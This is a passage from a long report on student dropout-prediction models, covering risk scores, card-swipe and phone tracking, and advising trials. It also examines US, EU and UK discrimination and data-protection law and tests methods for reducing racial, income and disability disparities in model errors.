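The Milwaukee model predicted which students would leave better than grades alone, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.67. Suppose 255 of 1,000 students were going to leave, as the report's figures imply, and advisers could contact 250. A list based on the model would include about 120 of those who leave, and a list based on grades about 89. The report compares accuracy by students' stage, transfer status and grades, but not by race. EAB's own general guidance on equitable models, published on its website, tells universities to track performance across demographic groups.

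The scores' effect on students depended on how advisers used them. Faculty told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students towards "easier" majors and away from mathematics and science. Navigate's Major Explorer function showed advisers how a student's risk might fall if she changed subject. According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), staff with access to the scores had rarely learned how EAB calculated them, and administrators at several universities did not know that race was an input. An adviser without this information could not tell whether a high risk score reflected a student's own record or the average record of students of her race.

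Ed Venit, an EAB executive, told Feathers that universities choose the variables, and that including race was meant to highlight disparities and push universities to act on them. An EAB spokesperson said the company was reviewing the use of demographic data with its clients. Texas A&M stopped showing the scores to advisers and asked for new models without race, while Houston changed nothing. At Amherst, some staff seemed to have lost access to the scores, though one professor could still see them, and the university would not confirm any change. Milwaukee did not answer The Markup's questions for the follow-up story.

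Removing race from prediction models may change little. Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that an algorithm can infer race from combinations such as postal code, high school and family income. Research published by Education Next (2021) found that removing demographic predictors had no effect on how well models predicted college completion. The strongest predictors, grades and credits earned, were linked to race.

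EAB still sells predictive scores. According to its *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025), machine learning has been part of its "support-level scoring" since 2015. The FAQ does not list the model's inputs, so a university would have to check the report on its own model to find out whether race is one of them.

### Card swipes at the University of Arizona

Of these universities, the University of Arizona came closest to using behavioural features like those in the Chinese card studies. Sudha Ram, a professor of management information systems there, used three years of first-year students' card records (Blue, 2018, *Researcher Looks at 'Digital Traces' to Help Students*). Students use the cards at nearly 700 places, including dormitories, the library, the gym and vending machines.

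Ram counted two students as socially connected if they repeatedly used their cards at the same place at about the same time. She mapped these connections in two-week periods over 12 weeks to see whether each student's circle was growing or shrinking, and she measured how regular the student's routine was. Students with irregular routines and few connections were most likely to leave. A student who works most evenings, or who lives with her parents and eats at home, will also tend to have few recorded connections, even if she has many friends.

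Together with demographic information and other predictors, these measures identified 85 to 90 per cent of the students who did not return. Ram gave the example of finding 1,800 of 2,000 leavers. The missed-student rate was therefore 10 to 15 per cent, but these figures do not count needless flags. If the 2,000 leavers were among 10,000 first-years, and the model also flagged a quarter of the 8,000 who stayed, more than half of its 3,800 flags would be needless.

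According to AZPM's *Student ID Card Research Raises Privacy Concerns* (2018), the university kept a record of every use of about 60,000 active cards, and the card's terms did not mention what happened to the data. Ram received the records without names or card numbers, and argued that this protected students' privacy. Kay Mathiesen, who taught information ethics at the university, disagreed and thought the university should have told students about the recording. Only a few technically minded students in Mathiesen's digital privacy class had realised that the university collected the data.

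The project was research, and advisers did not receive its predictions. Angela Baldasare, the official in charge of the university's retention data, told AZPM that card records could be used for advising, but only after a campus discussion, because they go beyond the data people expect a university to use for academic support. She also said students should be able to opt out.

Advisers did get lists from a separate system made by the company Civitas Learning. It used about 800 data points, including financial aid and activity on the course website, to pick out the 20 per cent of students in each college most at risk. Baldasare put its accuracy at about 73 per cent on the first day of classes. If she meant the share of correct predictions, predicting that everyone would return would have been more accurate, because more than 80 per cent of first-years did. The share who returned rose from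 80.5 to 83.3 per cent in a year, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the lists caused the rise.

### Phones that take attendance

SpotterEDU, whose app records class attendance, worked with nearly 40 schools in 2019 and logged more than 1.5 million check-ins that year, according to The Washington Post's *Colleges are turning students' phones into surveillance machines* (2019). Its Bluetooth beacons, each the size of a deck of cards, signal to students' phones within range. Installers put them on walls and ceilings, preferably out of sight, and the company would not let the newspaper photograph them in classrooms.

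At Syracuse University, seven beacons covered Jeff Rubin's lecture course of 340 students. Students earned attendance points through the app, and missed classes could lower their grades, according to The Press Democrat's version of the story. Rubin contacted absent students and said the lecture had never been so full.

When attendance counts towards the grade, a model that uses attendance as a feature would predict grades quite well even if absent students learned just as much, because they lose marks for being absent. A student who sleeps through a morning class after a night shift would lose marks, and the model would also rate them as higher risk.

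Students were divided about the app. *Bluetooth app tracks class attendance at SU*, an article in the Syracuse student newspaper The Daily Orange, quotes one who did not mind if an app tracked her. Rubin told the paper that he used it because he cared about his students, not for surveillance. A trial at the University of Missouri covered about 20 courses and fewer than 2 per cent of students, CampusIDNews reported, and students could sign a sheet instead. The university said the app had no GPS tracking and could not find students after they left class, according to the civil liberties group FIRE.

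Degree Analytics, a company in Austin, Texas, tracks students through campus Wi-Fi, according to Sanchez's student newspaper article *Privacy concerns arise due to location tracking at some US universities*. Wi-Fi covers far more than classrooms, and a record of a phone connecting in a dormitory at half past one gives much the same information as a door log.

WOSU (2018) reported that one attendance-app company was testing beacons in financial aid offices and tutoring centres to offer students more help. A student's repeated visits to the aid office would be a much more direct sign of money trouble than her bedtime. She might benefit if the company used the visits only to offer help, but if they also fed a risk score, seeking financial aid could raise her predicted risk of dropping out.

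Reports on both products date from around 2019 and 2020, so they cannot establish which universities still use SpotterEDU or Degree Analytics in 2026.

### What the label means to a student

The clearest testimony from students comes from Wisconsin. Townsend and Newton learned of the scores from Feathers, not their school. Newton wrote in The Markup that the words "high risk" single out students of colour and discourage people who are already struggling. At the time he was finishing high school, earning college credits, working three jobs and leading his school's Black Student Union. Townsend thought the state should use the data to improve schools in high-risk areas. They do not give their own scores, so their account shows how students feel about having such a system, but not what happened to those it flagged.

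Townsend also describes how low expectations can affect students without an algorithm. After she had a year of uneven grades, her counsellor would not recommend her for advanced classes. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she enjoyed the courses. A counsellor who also saw a high-risk label might be even less willing to recommend such a student, but her case cannot show whether this happens.

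Researchers have raised the same worry about universities. The Education Next article notes that lower predicted chances for Black students could bring them more support, but that being called "at risk" could deepen doubts they already have about succeeding. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further and argues that dropout prediction carries on an old habit of stigmatising the "dropout", however accurate the predictions are. If so, equal error rates would not remove the harm. Both are arguments about what a label might do. Neither the Wisconsin testimony nor the reports on tracking include a survey of flagged students, so this evidence can't show how many would avoid a doctor or an aid office for fear that the visit would count against them.

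### Outreach that followed a flag

Some programmes that act on predictions have helped students. The strongest evidence is a six-year randomised trial cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested MAAPS, an advising programme that used student data to guide advisers, and found that it raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by seven percentage points. Because the trial assigned students at random, other changes on campus cannot explain the gain. The figure is for one campus, though, and it measures the effect of the whole advising programme, not the predictions alone.

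Georgia State had also run a larger system since 2012. Dutta (2026) reports in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* that the system checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against about 800 risk factors and has prompted more than 250,000 meetings with advisers. The university hired more advisers so that students heard from someone within about 48 hours of an alert. It also gave small grants to students who were doing well academically but owed the university a modest sum. Graduation rates rose, and the gaps by race, ethnicity and income narrowed sharply, according to the university's own figures. Dutta attributes much of the improvement to the extra advisers and the money.

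A grant deals with the cause of some students' trouble. A small payment might let the bar worker drop several shifts, which a message about her attendance would not do.

Purdue University's Course Signals shows how an evaluation without a proper comparison can mislead. From 2007 it used students' grades, background and activity on the course website to show them a red, yellow or green light, and lecturers followed up with messages. Purdue reported fewer low grades and better retention. Critics pointed out that students who stay longer have more chances to take such courses. Suppose 1,000 students each take one Course Signals course a year, and 200 of them leave after the first year. Even if the lights had no effect, all 800 students who took two or more courses would have stayed beyond the first year, and all 200 who took only one would have left.

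Trials in schools have had modest results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial by the US Department of Education in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. Half the schools, chosen at random, adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were often absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems in the trial also reduced course failures. The schools had serious trouble putting the systems into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar findings.

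None of these trials compared missed-student rates between groups. Even Georgia State, which reports narrower graduation gaps, may not know whether its scores miss more students in one group than another. In *EAB risk score reports (Georgia State University)*, Feathers describes asking the university for its risk data and being told that advisers could see an individual student's race and gender, but that the university did not break the scores down by those categories.

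## What discrimination and data protection law requires

A university that raised students' risk scores because they were Black would be discriminating on purpose, which is unlawful in the United States, the European Union and Britain. Behavioural models rarely do this, but a model can apply the same rule to all students and still burden Black students more, for example by raising the score of everyone who sleeps less than six hours. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

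Where the law forbids such effects, a complainant must show that the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The university must then justify the rule, and the two sides may argue over whether a less harmful one would work nearly as well. Sleep features could be hard to justify, because they added almost nothing to the model's accuracy in the campus-card study by Yao and colleagues.

### Race and neutral rules in the United States

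Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and nearly every American university receives it. From the 1970s, Education Department regulations extended the ban to neutral criteria with discriminatory effects. According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for colleges, the department's Office for Civil Rights could investigate a policy that harmed one race more than others. The university then had to prove that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

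Only the government, not students, could enforce these regulations against unequal effects, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

The government has now given up that power. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025 through a Federal Register rule, *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). The U.S. Department of Education announced the same change on 23 July 2026, and its rule, *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), took effect the next day. Neither department sought public comment first, and the law firm Nixon Peabody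 expected opponents to challenge the Education Department's rule in court partly for that reason.

The Justice Department argues that Congress banned only intentional discrimination, and that institutions afraid of liability for unequal results will start treating people by race to even out those results. Sixty civil rights and education groups, in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), object that the change will permit policies that disproportionately harm students by race, colour and national origin. The Justice Department had already answered a related objection, that unequal effects can expose hidden prejudice, by saying in the Federal Register that investigators and plaintiffs may still use data on unequal results as evidence of intent.

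Discriminatory intent is hard to prove when a university uses a risk model. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that such intent requires acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Suppose an audit finds that a sleep feature leads a model to flag 30 per cent of Black students and 20 per cent of white students. If the university keeps the feature because it improves predictions slightly, its knowledge of the gap doesn't prove intent. Before July 2026, the Office for Civil Rights could still have demanded a justification.

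Some states go further than the federal government. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among those where universities still have obligations. Universities in every state must also keep compliance data and give it to the Education Department on request. The firm adds that data showing consistent use of neutral criteria may be a university's best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, which is a practical reason to keep auditing.

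In early November 2026 the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents, on subjects including racial harassment and race-conscious admissions (The EDU Ledger, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, 2026). The departments describe the documents as "no longer enforceable" (Walsh, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*, 2026). Title VI has not changed, since only Congress can amend it.

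### Using race to correct a model

A university that finds a racial gap might include race as an input to the model, as the Navigate advising software did, or set a different cut-off for each race. In the United States, either step is now legally riskier than leaving the gap alone. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An institution that classifies people by race must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method. The case concerned admissions, but the Justice Department relies on it to oppose any use of race to even out results. A tutoring list with separate cut-offs for Black and white students would be easy to challenge.

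Under a rule proposed by the Internal Revenue Service, private colleges could also lose their tax exemption for any racial discrimination, whatever its intent and even if it is otherwise legal (Quinn, 2026, *Higher Ed Groups Condemn Proposal That Could Ax Private College Tax Exemptions*).

Measuring a model's errors by race changes nobody's score, so it carries much less risk. It is less clear what a university may do with the result. It could compare two models that both ignore race and choose the one with the smaller gap. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's admissions rules, which did not use race, although the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. However, in July 2025 the Attorney General warned recipients of federal money not to use neutral criteria as substitutes for race. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, another law firm's briefing,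 notes that the Attorney General told universities in guidance to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, yet a few months later the Justice Department abolished liability for that impact.

Title VI does not cover income, and in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), a school funding case, the Supreme Court declined to give poverty the constitutional protection that race has. The bar worker therefore has no federal discrimination claim merely because a model picked up her job or her lack of money. For the same reason, a university can help her by adding family income to the model or using a lower cut-off for low-income students, provided it is not using income as a cover for race.

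### Disability in the United States

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 protects disabled students at institutions that receive federal money, and the Americans with Disabilities Act imposes similar duties. Under both laws, an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity is a disability. Congress listed sleeping and concentrating among those activities in 2008, and a condition that comes and goes counts if it substantially limits such an activity when active. Many students with depression therefore qualify.

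The Section 504 regulations forbid criteria that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people, much as the Title VI regulations once did for race. They also require universities to adjust academic requirements where necessary, though a student usually has to ask and provide evidence. In July 2026 the Education Department dropped old guidelines on vocational education and references to them in an appendix to the Section 504 regulations. The substantive regulations did not change, according to the Federal Register's *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (2026). Under Executive Order 14281, however, agencies are to give low priority to enforcing any rule that includes disparate-impact liability, so a student who complains about a sleep feature may get little federal help.

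She can go to court instead, but judges disagree about whether Section 504 allows claims based on unequal effects. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court assumed that the law covers some unequal effects and asked whether disabled people had "meaningful access" to the benefit in question. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee ruled that Section 504 does not permit such claims. In 2021, a federal appeals court in California allowed one by blind college students.

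### Risk scores and health data in the European Union

EU directives forbid indirect racial discrimination in education, but the main directive on disability covers employment and vocational training. A disabled university student may therefore have to rely on national law. The EU's rules on AI and personal data apply more directly to student prediction.

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. The education entry covers systems meant to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. It does not mention dropout prediction, but a model that predicts failure might count as evaluating learning outcomes, because the entry includes evaluations used to steer a student's learning. The argument is stronger if advisers use the score to move a student to an easier course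 than if they use it only to decide whom to call.

The EU AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that do minor or preparatory work, but not those that profile people. Estimating a person's performance from their behaviour is profiling, so a university whose system falls under the list's education entry could not use this exemption. The supplier would have to check the system's data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The university would have to tell students that it uses the system in decisions about them.

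None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for education and the other uses in Annex III as 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, so a university that buys software in 2026 may not get the Act's full benefit for some years.

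The same amendment widens the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help an auditor who needs to know which students have a disability. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover a system that judged students' moods from their voices, but not one that predicted their grades from door swipes.

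The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in full. It forbids the use of health data unless a specific condition is met, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice reads this category broadly. In 2022 it held that data revealing a sensitive trait only indirectly gets the same protection. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though nobody can be certain who will take them. A door log reveals much less about illness than a medicine order and may fall outside the category, but a university that analyses sleep records to find depressed students is almost certainly using health data.

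People also have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right can apply even when an adviser makes the final decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An adviser who cuts the funding of everyone on a list would therefore not protect the university. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. A college would struggle to provide one if it could not find out from its supplier why a student got her score, as in the example by McConvey and colleagues.

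### Britain's Equality Act and Jisc's code

Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the university can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Race and disability are both protected characteristics, so a British student could bring the claim about sleep and race that American federal law no longer supports.

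Disabled students have two further protections. A university must not treat a student unfavourably because of something that arises from her disability, such as long sleep caused by depression, unless it can justify the treatment. She can bring a claim without statistics about other students. The university has a defence if it did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that she was disabled. The university must also make reasonable adjustments, and must plan for disabled students in general before any of them asks.

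These duties also apply to marking. In 2024 the High Court upheld a ruling that the University of Bristol had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with severe social anxiety, by assessing her through interviews and presentations without adjusting them for her. A model trained on marks like hers would learn from the results of unlawful assessment.

The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that law's limits on automated decisions, but kept stricter limits on decisions that use health and other sensitive data. Universities differ in how they justify student analytics. Sheffield Hallam University's *Data Usage* gives the university's legitimate interest in supporting students as the legal basis, and lists declared disabilities among the data. Legitimate interest is enough for ordinary personal data, but health data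 needs a further legal condition.

Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, publishes a voluntary *Code of practice for learning analytics*. The code asks universities to get students' consent before using sensitive data such as ethnicity. It also tells them to avoid spurious correlations, understand what incomplete data implies, and prevent labels from biasing staff. It contains no test for unequal error rates, so a university could follow it and still not know whether its model misses poor students more often than others. Jisc also supplies a platform that combines attendance, engagement and other institutional data, which the University of Northampton chose for use across the university from September 2026 (Jisc, 2026).

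In October 2026 Jisc added guidance on AI. *The ethical application of AI in learning analytics* (Downes, 2026) quotes its position that universities remain responsible for student data when an outside company provides the tool. Under the guidance, staff can "understand" a model through validation and monitoring without being able to read its internal workings. Downes thinks the document uses "ethical" in a legal sense more than a moral one. Validation would protect students only if it reported results separately for each group.

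### One sleep feature under three legal systems

Suppose a university gives sleep trackers to 1,000 students, 150 of whom have long-lasting depression. Its model treats long hours in bed as a sign that a student may not pass. It flags 60 of the 150 (40 per cent) and 85 of the other 850 (10 per cent). Among students who go on to pass, it flags 35 of the 110 with depression (32 per cent) and 45 of the 750 others (6 per cent). Without the sleep feature, the model would miss two more of the 140 students who do not pass.

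If a flag brings only an offer of tutoring, a discrimination claim would probably fail in all three places, because a student who can decline the offer has lost little. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2018, when it held that Swansea University had not treated a disabled man unfavourably by paying him a pension that he argued should have been larger. The data protection rules apply whatever the flag leads to, so a British or EU university might still be breaking the law by using the sleep records at all.

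If a student loses her scholarship because of a flag, the legal answers differ. In the United States, a student with depression who is passing her courses could sue under Section 504, but her chances would depend partly on which appeals court covers her state. It may be more practical to ask the university to score her without the sleep data, as an adjustment for her disability. She wouldn't then have to prove anything about the other 149 students, but she would have to know that the model uses sleep.

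In the EU, the university's main problem would be the GDPR. If the sleep records count as health data, the university would probably need a student's explicit consent to use them in an automated decision about her funding, and she can hardly consent freely if she fears losing her scholarship by refusing. The AI Act would add nothing before December 2027, and perhaps nothing afterwards, because the education entry in its list of high-risk uses does not mention scholarships.

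The student's discrimination claim is strongest in Britain. She lost money because of her long sleep, which arose from depression. The university would have to show that this treatment was proportionate, even though dropping the sleep feature would mean missing only two more struggling students out of 140. It could also argue that it did not know she was ill, but that defence fails if she declared her depression at enrolment, even if the staff who built the model never looked at the disability records.

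## Tests of ways to reduce the disparities

In the invented sleep-tracker example, the university could drop the disputed feature with almost no loss of accuracy. Tests on real records have had more mixed results. Researchers have changed the data a model receives, the way it learns and the scores it produces, and some have proposed changing how universities respond when a model flags a student. Nearly all the tests used enrolment records, marks or clicks on course websites, so they are only indirect evidence about door logs and sleep trackers.

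### Demographic variables as inputs

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use variables such as race, sex and family income as inputs. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues reviewed the arguments in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) and concluded that universities should normally use these variables to check a model's fairness but not to make its predictions.

The main argument for including protected attributes such as race in these models is accuracy. If racism gives two students with the same record different chances of graduating, a model can predict the difference only if it has data on race. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that adding race substantially improved predictions of college grades, but later studies with more kinds of data found no such gain. In 2021, Renzhe Yu and colleagues found no significant benefit for dropout predictions but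 still favoured including protected attributes. They argued that leaving them out could amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves the status quo.

Sometimes a model that includes race is more accurate because the grades it predicts reflect prejudice. In 2013 Wolff and colleagues predicted course grades better when they included race, because students from a historically disadvantaged group got lower final grades than others with the same assignment marks and participation. Baker and colleagues blame biased instructors for the gap. A university that used such a model would tell those same instructors that these students were at higher risk.

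Using race in a model can also mislead staff about individuals. A white student from a wealthy family might get a low risk score despite failing several courses. A Black student's score might stay high after the university had improved Black students' prospects, because the model was trained on data from earlier years. Racial categories are also crude. In Seattle, nearly 40 per cent of pupils recorded as Black or African-American speak a language other than English at home.

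Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if the variables are left out, staff who see only a student's behaviour may blame her for it. An adviser who saw a student's late returns to her dormitory, but not her bar job, would probably offer advice about sleep. Baker and colleagues suggest giving staff the context alongside the prediction, for example that a homeless student may miss school for reasons she cannot control. The school can do this only if it knows which students are homeless.

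### What happens when researchers remove them

In *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses without demographic variables. Their four datasets covered 12,411 engineering students in Colombia, 22,437 Open University students, 480 pupils mostly from Kuwait and Jordan, and 1,044 course records from Portuguese secondary schools.

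The models lost almost no accuracy as long as they had data on marks or study activity. For a tree-based model, the typical error in predicting the Colombian students' exam scores rose from 14.3 to 14.4 points. The error in predicting the Portuguese pupils' grades fell slightly, from 1.54 to 1.49 points on a 20-point scale. In the Open University data, the F1 score stayed at 0.91.

Models that were given demographic variables always used them, and in the tree-based models these variables accounted for 8 to 26 per cent of total feature importance. Deleting the demographic terms from a linear model already fitted to the Open University data changed a third of its predictions. This figure overstates the effect of leaving the variables out from the start, because a model fitted without them would have given the other features different weights.

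Removing the variables narrowed some group gaps without closing them. The researchers divided the lowest group's rate of favourable predictions by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. For Open University students with different levels of earlier education, the ratio rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. For the pupils in the Middle East, grouped by which parent was responsible for them, it rose from 0.30 to 0.63. Both ratios remain below the four-fifths threshold.

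One gap grew among the Portuguese pupils. The ratio of average predicted grades between groups with different travel times to school fell from 0.87 to 0.80. Cohausz and colleagues suspect that the demographic variables had been correcting for their own influence on other features.

The same could easily happen with a door log. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents work nights, and 10 per cent of both workers and non-workers fail. Ninety of the workers return late because of their jobs, and nine of those fail. Another 100 residents, none of whom work nights, return late because they are out drinking, and 40 of those fail. A model without data on jobs would treat all 190 late returners alike, and 26 per cent of them fail. If the university flags them all, it flags 90 per cent of the workers and 11 per cent of the non-workers, although the two groups are equally likely to fail. With data on jobs, the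 university could flag the 100 drinkers and none of the workers.

The finding that demographic data add little accuracy may also not hold in a student's first weeks. In the earlier research that Cohausz and colleagues reviewed, these variables mattered more when there were few marks or activity records, as is the case for a first-term early warning system.

### Dropping or reshaping behavioural features

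A university could also remove the behavioural features it suspects stand in for disadvantage. Baker and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which predicts the outcome only because of its link to a demographic variable, from a mediating variable, which affects the outcome. Their example of a proxy is the cheese the American government once gave poor families. If only poor families received it, the cheese would predict dropout exactly as well as poverty does, and removing poverty from a model while keeping the cheese would change nothing. School absences are a mediating variable if poverty causes them and they lead to dropout whether or not a pupil is poor. Baker and colleagues would treat the cheese like poverty, but they see a case for using absences, which a school can do something about.

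Bedtime could be either, as the three invented dormitories showed, and a university needs data on income or jobs to find out which. In the example with the drinkers, it is a mixture. Dropping late return would spare the 81 night workers who were going to pass, but the university would also lose its only sign of the 40 drinkers who were going to fail. Long sleep caused by depression may not lower marks in itself, which would make it a proxy, but detecting it could lead a student to a doctor. A university might reasonably use it to offer medical help but not to decide funding.

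Dropping a feature can reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. Researchers found this with sleep estimates in the Chinese card study, but they did not test whether the model became fairer without them.

A less drastic method keeps a feature but adjusts it so that every group has the same distribution of values. The disparate impact remover does this using each student's rank within their group. If the typical low-income student returns at 1 a.m. and the typical better-off student at 11 p.m., the method would give both the same return time, such as midnight. It would treat a student as late only if she returned late compared with her own group. The method requires knowing every student's group, so a university without income data could not use it to reduce an income gap.

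Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, tested the remover on 25,690 Open University students, using nine inputs such as average marks and total clicks. They predicted whether a student would pass or would fail or withdraw, and their logistic regression was right about 75 per cent of the time. Before any correction, it was more likely to flag successful students as at risk if they were male, older, disabled or from deprived areas. The remover narrowed but did not close the gaps by sex, age and disability. Leaving the deprivation index out of the model worked best for the deprivation gap. Neither correction reduced accuracy much.

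Opoku and colleagues say that missing a struggling student is the more serious error, but their main measure compares how often the model recognises successful students. The narrower gaps therefore mean that rates of needless flags are more equal between groups, but rates of missed students may not be. The remover also adjusts features one at a time. After the adjustment, night workers' bedtimes might look like everyone else's, but the combination of late returns, missed breakfasts and empty evenings could still identify them.

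### Reweighting past students

Instead of changing the features, a university can change how much each past student counts when it fits the model. Reweighting gives a student in group a with outcome y the weight

w = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | a),

which is the share of all students with that outcome divided by the share of her own group with it. In the invented dormitories, 16 per cent of all students fail. Where late return merely reflects income, 30 per cent of low-income students and 10 per cent of the others fail. Each low-income student who failed therefore counts as 0.53 of a student, and each better-off student who failed counts as 1.6.

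With these weights, 16 per cent of each income group fails, as do 16 per cent of late returners and 16 per cent of early returners. The model correctly learns to ignore the door log, but every student then gets the same score, so the scores can't be used to decide whom to tutor. In the dormitory where late nights lower grades, the two groups fail at nearly the same rate, so the weights are all close to 1 and the model rightly keeps the feature. Where the reasons for returning late differ by group, exactly 16 per cent of each group fails. Every weight is then 1, so reweighting changes nothing, and flags are still right 11 per cent of the time for one group and 30 per cent for the other.

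Opoku and colleagues found that reweighting generally kept the gaps small with little loss of accuracy. In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) predicted which of 215 pupils taking an advanced statistics course at seven Indiana high schools would score below 3 out of 5 in the final exam. They found that rebalancing the data did not always reduce bias. Removing sensitive variables did not necessarily reduce it either, because related variables could give the models the same information.

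Better data on the pupils' own work helped more. Models that also had records of practice for the first unit review relied less on demographic variables, and identified at-risk pupils while remaining fair across groups. However, their predictions had to wait until that assignment ended, around 20 November. The comparison by poverty is also uncertain, because only about 33 pupils qualified for free or cheaper school lunches.

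### Copying rare kinds of behaviour

Oversampling increases an under-represented group's share of the training data by copying some of its members' records. The groups are usually demographic. In *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues instead copied records of students with rare patterns of behaviour, on the theory that a model predicts poorly for a minority when its training data includes too few people who behave as they do.

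Cock and colleagues studied 191 students on a linear algebra course at a European university and 264 middle-school pupils who played the tug-of-war game described earlier. Earlier research had used records of videos, quizzes and study times to sort the university students into five profiles, ranging from steady workers to those who struggled with every aspect of managing their study. The pupils were sorted into six profiles by how they explored the game. The researchers copied the data of students from the rarer profiles and refitted the models.

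Before this, the linear algebra model missed 56 per cent of struggling women and 43 per cent of struggling men. The game model missed 70 per cent of struggling boys and 53 per cent of struggling girls. The data contained nearly equal numbers of each, so a shortage of boys cannot explain the gap. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the share of struggling students missed differed between groups. "Background" means the country of the school diploma for university students and, for pupils, which of two schools they attended, one of them in a wealthier area.

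| Oversampling by | Linear algebra, sex | Linear algebra, background | Game, sex | Game, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Combined demographic groups | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Behaviour profiles | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Oversampling by behaviour narrowed every gap, though usually by less than oversampling by combined demographic groups. Balancing a single trait could widen the gap on another. When the researchers balanced only the sexes on the linear algebra course, the gap between women and men fell from 13 points to 7, but the gap by country grew from 16 to 26. Every kind of oversampling also raised the overall AUC on that course from a weak 0.63, but hardly changed it in the game.

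These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers tried several ways of copying students' records and reported the one that left the smallest gaps. If women failed the linear algebra course at the average rate, about 28 of them failed, so each of the ten rounds of testing included only about three. Behavioural oversampling also widened the gap between men and women in needless flags on that course.

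The method makes its copies without demographic data, which would suit a university that does not record income or jobs. But Cock and colleagues used sex and background to choose between the ways of copying, and a university without such data could not tell whether the gaps had shrunk. In door logs, a cluster of students who return after 1 a.m. might include bar workers, gamers and people with insomnia. Copying all their records would make late nights more common in the data without helping the model distinguish between these groups.

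### Adjusting the scores a college buys

A college that buys its early warning system can seldom change the model's inputs or training, and often controls only how it uses the scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods designed for this situation, using records of 168,550 students starting programmes at the Ontario college. The records covered admissions, enrolment and background, but not sleep or dormitories. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a similar tree-based model and treated it as a black box. They set up each adjustment on a quarter of the records and measured its effects on another quarter, 42,138 students.

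The table gives the results as percentages. "Missed" means the share of students who did not complete their programmes and whom the model had not flagged.

| Method | Women / men missed | Domestic / international missed | Domestic / international flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 56 / 41 | 44 / 56 | 24 / 8 |
| One tuned cut-off | 61 / 45 | 50 / 56 | 21 / 8 |
| Separate correction for each group | 56 / 41 | 44 / 56 | 24 / 8 |
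| Reversing borderline predictions | 50 / 34 | 38 / 58 | 29 / 8 |
| Reversing predictions by bias score | 84 / 73 | 44 / 55 | 24 / 9 |
| Correcting predictions that depend on group | 56 / 41 | 44 / 77 | 24 / 4 |
| Equal flag rates | 12 / 12 | 16 / 9 | 53 / 56 |

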